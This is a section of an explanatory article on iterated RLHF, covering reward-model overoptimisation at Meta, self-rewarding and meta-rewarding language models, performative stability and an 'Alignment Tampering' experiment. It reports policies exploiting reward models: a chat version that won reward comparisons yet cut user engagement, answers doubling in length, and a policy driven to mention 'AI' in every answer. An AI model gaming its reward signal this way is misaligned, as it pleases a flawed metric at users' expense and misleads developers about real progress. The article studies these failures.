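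### Do the policies get better?

A reward model can also be closer to human preferences in the sense that training with it produces behaviour people prefer. For the image models, the researchers trained the same generator once with the old reward model and once with the new one. Twelve annotators compared the results on 100 prompts and preferred the image from the generator trained with the new reward model 77.5% of the time. The new reward model was also built on a newer language model, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new comparisons.

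Meta tested new versions of its chat models by giving them to randomly chosen groups of real users for a week. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement. Nie and colleagues describe the twelfth version as a failure caused by overoptimisation. On prompts from users' conversations, the reward model scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50% to 65%. On prompts from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7%. Among real users, the depth of engagement fell by 2.9%, and its breadth hardly changed. Even after many rounds of fresh data, there was still a risk that a policy would exploit its reward model.

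Meta has since treated a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning, and the next three versions raised engagement again. Not all of the gains came from better reward models, since the product also changed in ways such as letting characters send images. Engagement is also a questionable target, because people may chat with a character for longer than they would choose to on reflection.

Updating the reward model more often doesn't guarantee steady progress either. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) tested a loop that updates the reward model and the policy in turn after every batch of 64 prompts. Earlier algorithms of this kind improved at first and then collapsed. The new algorithm avoided the collapse, but a simulator made all the preference choices, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reward model came closer to people's preferences.

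### When AI supplies the labels

AI-generated labels make each round much cheaper. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a 70-billion-parameter language model scored its own answers out of 5 and then trained on the resulting preferences. The researchers compared its judgements with human rankings held out from training.

| Measure of agreement with people | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
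| Pairwise accuracy | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Answers with a perfect score that people also ranked first | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |

The model's agreement with human preferences, measured by pairwise accuracy, rose in every round without any new human labels. The larger gain came earlier, when examples of how to judge answers raised accuracy from 65.1% to 78.7%. In the third round, agreement fell slightly on the very best answers, which are the ones optimisation selects, though this drop may be due to chance. The average answer also more than doubled in length between the first and third rounds, which could be a sign of overoptimisation.

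*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added a step in which the model also judges its own judgements and learns from the result. The model's agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the improvement did not last into later rounds. Its agreement with GPT-4, measured on answers from the original model, kept rising over the four rounds, from 60.1% to 64.5%. A developer who checked only against GPT-4 would have concluded that the model was still getting better at judging. The average score it gave also rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds, which left little room to distinguish good answers from better ones.

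*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves that the influence of the initial model's quality shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so in theory self-training can overcome a bad start. But the reward in this analysis is the model's own probability for an answer. The proof therefore explains how a model can become more consistent with itself, which can happen without it moving towards human preferences.

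### Feedback loops

Human labels don't fully prevent this problem, because the policy still determines which answers people compare. Wolf and colleagues connect iterated RLHF with performative prediction, the study of predictions that change the thing they predict. A reward model is performatively stable if developers can optimise a policy against it, retrain it on that policy's answers and end up with the same reward model. Repeated retraining is guaranteed to converge on such a model only under some conditions, one of which is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. PPO can violate this condition, so successive reward models may never converge.

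A reward model can stop changing between rounds and still be wrong. Suppose people prefer answer a to answer b, but the reward model scores b higher and the policy always gives b. Every new pair then compares b with itself, so the new labels can't correct the error.

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately produced a similar failure. They trained a policy to give either good answers that mentioned "AI" or worse answers that didn't. GPT-4.1 ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness to create the preference data. Only the preferred answer mentioned "AI" in 41% of the resulting pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.1%. A survey of people showed a similar pattern.

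The reward model learned to favor the word "AI" itself. When two answers had similar content, it gave the one with the word a higher score 77% of the time, although GPT-4.1 preferred the one without it in 79% of such pairs. Training with PPO then raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to 100%, while the overall quality of the answers also improved. Once every answer contains the word, new pairs from the policy can no longer show that people prefer answers without it. Iterated RLHF slowed both the growth of the bias and the improvement in quality. The researchers built the link between quality and bias into the policy, so the experiment doesn't show how often such links arise in ordinary training.

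An old reward model can also influence its successor by helping to filter the human labels. *HPSv3++* discarded a human label whenever both the previous reward model and a general-purpose AI model disagreed with it. This removed about 29% of the labels for visual quality and 34% of those for following the prompt. Many of these labels were probably mistakes, but some may have recorded real preferences that both AI models had missed. The new test pairs came from the same filtered data, so accuracy on them can't show whether the new reward model also misses these preferences.
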